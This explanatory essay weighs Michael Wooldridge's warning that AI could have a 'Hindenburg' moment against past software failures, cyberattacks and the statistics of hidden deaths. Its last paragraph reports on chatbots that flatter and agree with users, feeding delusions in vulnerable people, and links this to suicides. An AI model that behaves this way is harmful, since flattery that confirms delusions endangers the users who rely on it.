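Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at the University of Oxford, told the Guardian in February 2026 that AI risked a "Hindenburg" moment, a reference to the German airship whose 1937 fire in New Jersey destroyed public interest in airships. He gave the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) the same month. Landymore's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster* reports two of his examples, a deadly software update for self-driving cars and a bad AI decision that ruins a major company. Wooldridge also described a hack that grounds airlines.

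Of the three scenarios, the self-driving update best fits the record of past control-software failures. It would put the same fault into many cars at once, and a car can kill without any other equipment failing. Crash reports and logs should also make it the easiest to recognise. But it would look like a series of crashes rather than one disaster unless something made many cars fail at the same time. A staged release could also catch a fault that appeared quickly.

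A hack that grounded airlines would be very expensive but probably not deadly, because an aircraft is safest on the ground. Airlines grounded thousands of A320s over a weekend in November 2025 to protect passengers. A hack that changed flight controls or air traffic data in mid-flight would be far more dangerous.

Ordinary software has also brought a company close to collapse. In August 2012 a faulty update at the American trading firm Knight Capital made its computers send millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes and had to be rescued by investors. An AI system that can trade or sign contracts could cause similar losses, but this would not be an engineering disaster, because nobody would die and no equipment would be damaged.

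The older accidents do not support Wooldridge's comparison with the Hindenburg, because the technologies survived them. Hospitals went back to using the Therac-25, Ariane 5 flew until 2023, and the 737 MAX returned to service after 20 months. Airplanes were about to replace airships, and a disaster may end a technology more easily when customers have an alternative.

### Deliberate attacks

The airline hack Wooldridge describes would be an attack, not an accident. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey also pointed to cyberattacks, though not clearly ahead of errors in critical infrastructure.

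The older accidents are little help in predicting whether an accident or an attack will come first. A fault that needs a rare coincidence may stay harmless for millions of hours, but an attacker can look for that coincidence and create it on purpose, at many sites on the same day. Attackers have already used control systems to cause harm, as in December 2015, when they cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the grid operators' computers. The operators restored power within hours, partly by switching equipment by hand, and nobody has reported any deaths.

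An attack could be easier to recognise than an accident, because operators may see someone else moving their controls, as they did in Ukraine. But it may be harder to show that AI made the difference. Investigators would need to work out, usually with no help from the attackers, whether they could have managed without AI.

### Deaths that nobody would count

Researchers could estimate the 2003 blackout's roughly 90 excess deaths in New York City only because those deaths fell within two days. Their results imply that about 320 people would have died there over those days anyway. If deaths vary at random, a count of that size typically varies by about its square root, or 18. The 90 extra deaths are five times that, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

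Suppose instead that an AI system in the city's hospitals caused the same 90 deaths over a whole year. About 58,000 people would normally die in that time, and chance alone would typically shift that total by about 240 (its square root), so 90 extra deaths would not stand out. The system would need to cause roughly 470 deaths a year before the total was clearly unusual. Even that might not be enough, because flu and hot summers make the real numbers vary much more.

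Mandatory reporting would not solve this problem, because people can report a death only if they connect it to the system. The OECD's definition covers indirect deaths, but someone would first have to trace them to the system.

According to Landymore, Wooldridge worries most about chatbots that sound human and agree with their users, which can feed delusions in vulnerable people. Landymore links such episodes to suicides and murders, and reports OpenAI's admission that more than half a million ChatGPT users a week have conversations that show signs of psychosis. Many of these people would have been ill without a chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure the harm chatbots cause. If chatbots made a small share of them worse, any resulting deaths would happen one at a time, in different places, and most records would list only a suicide.
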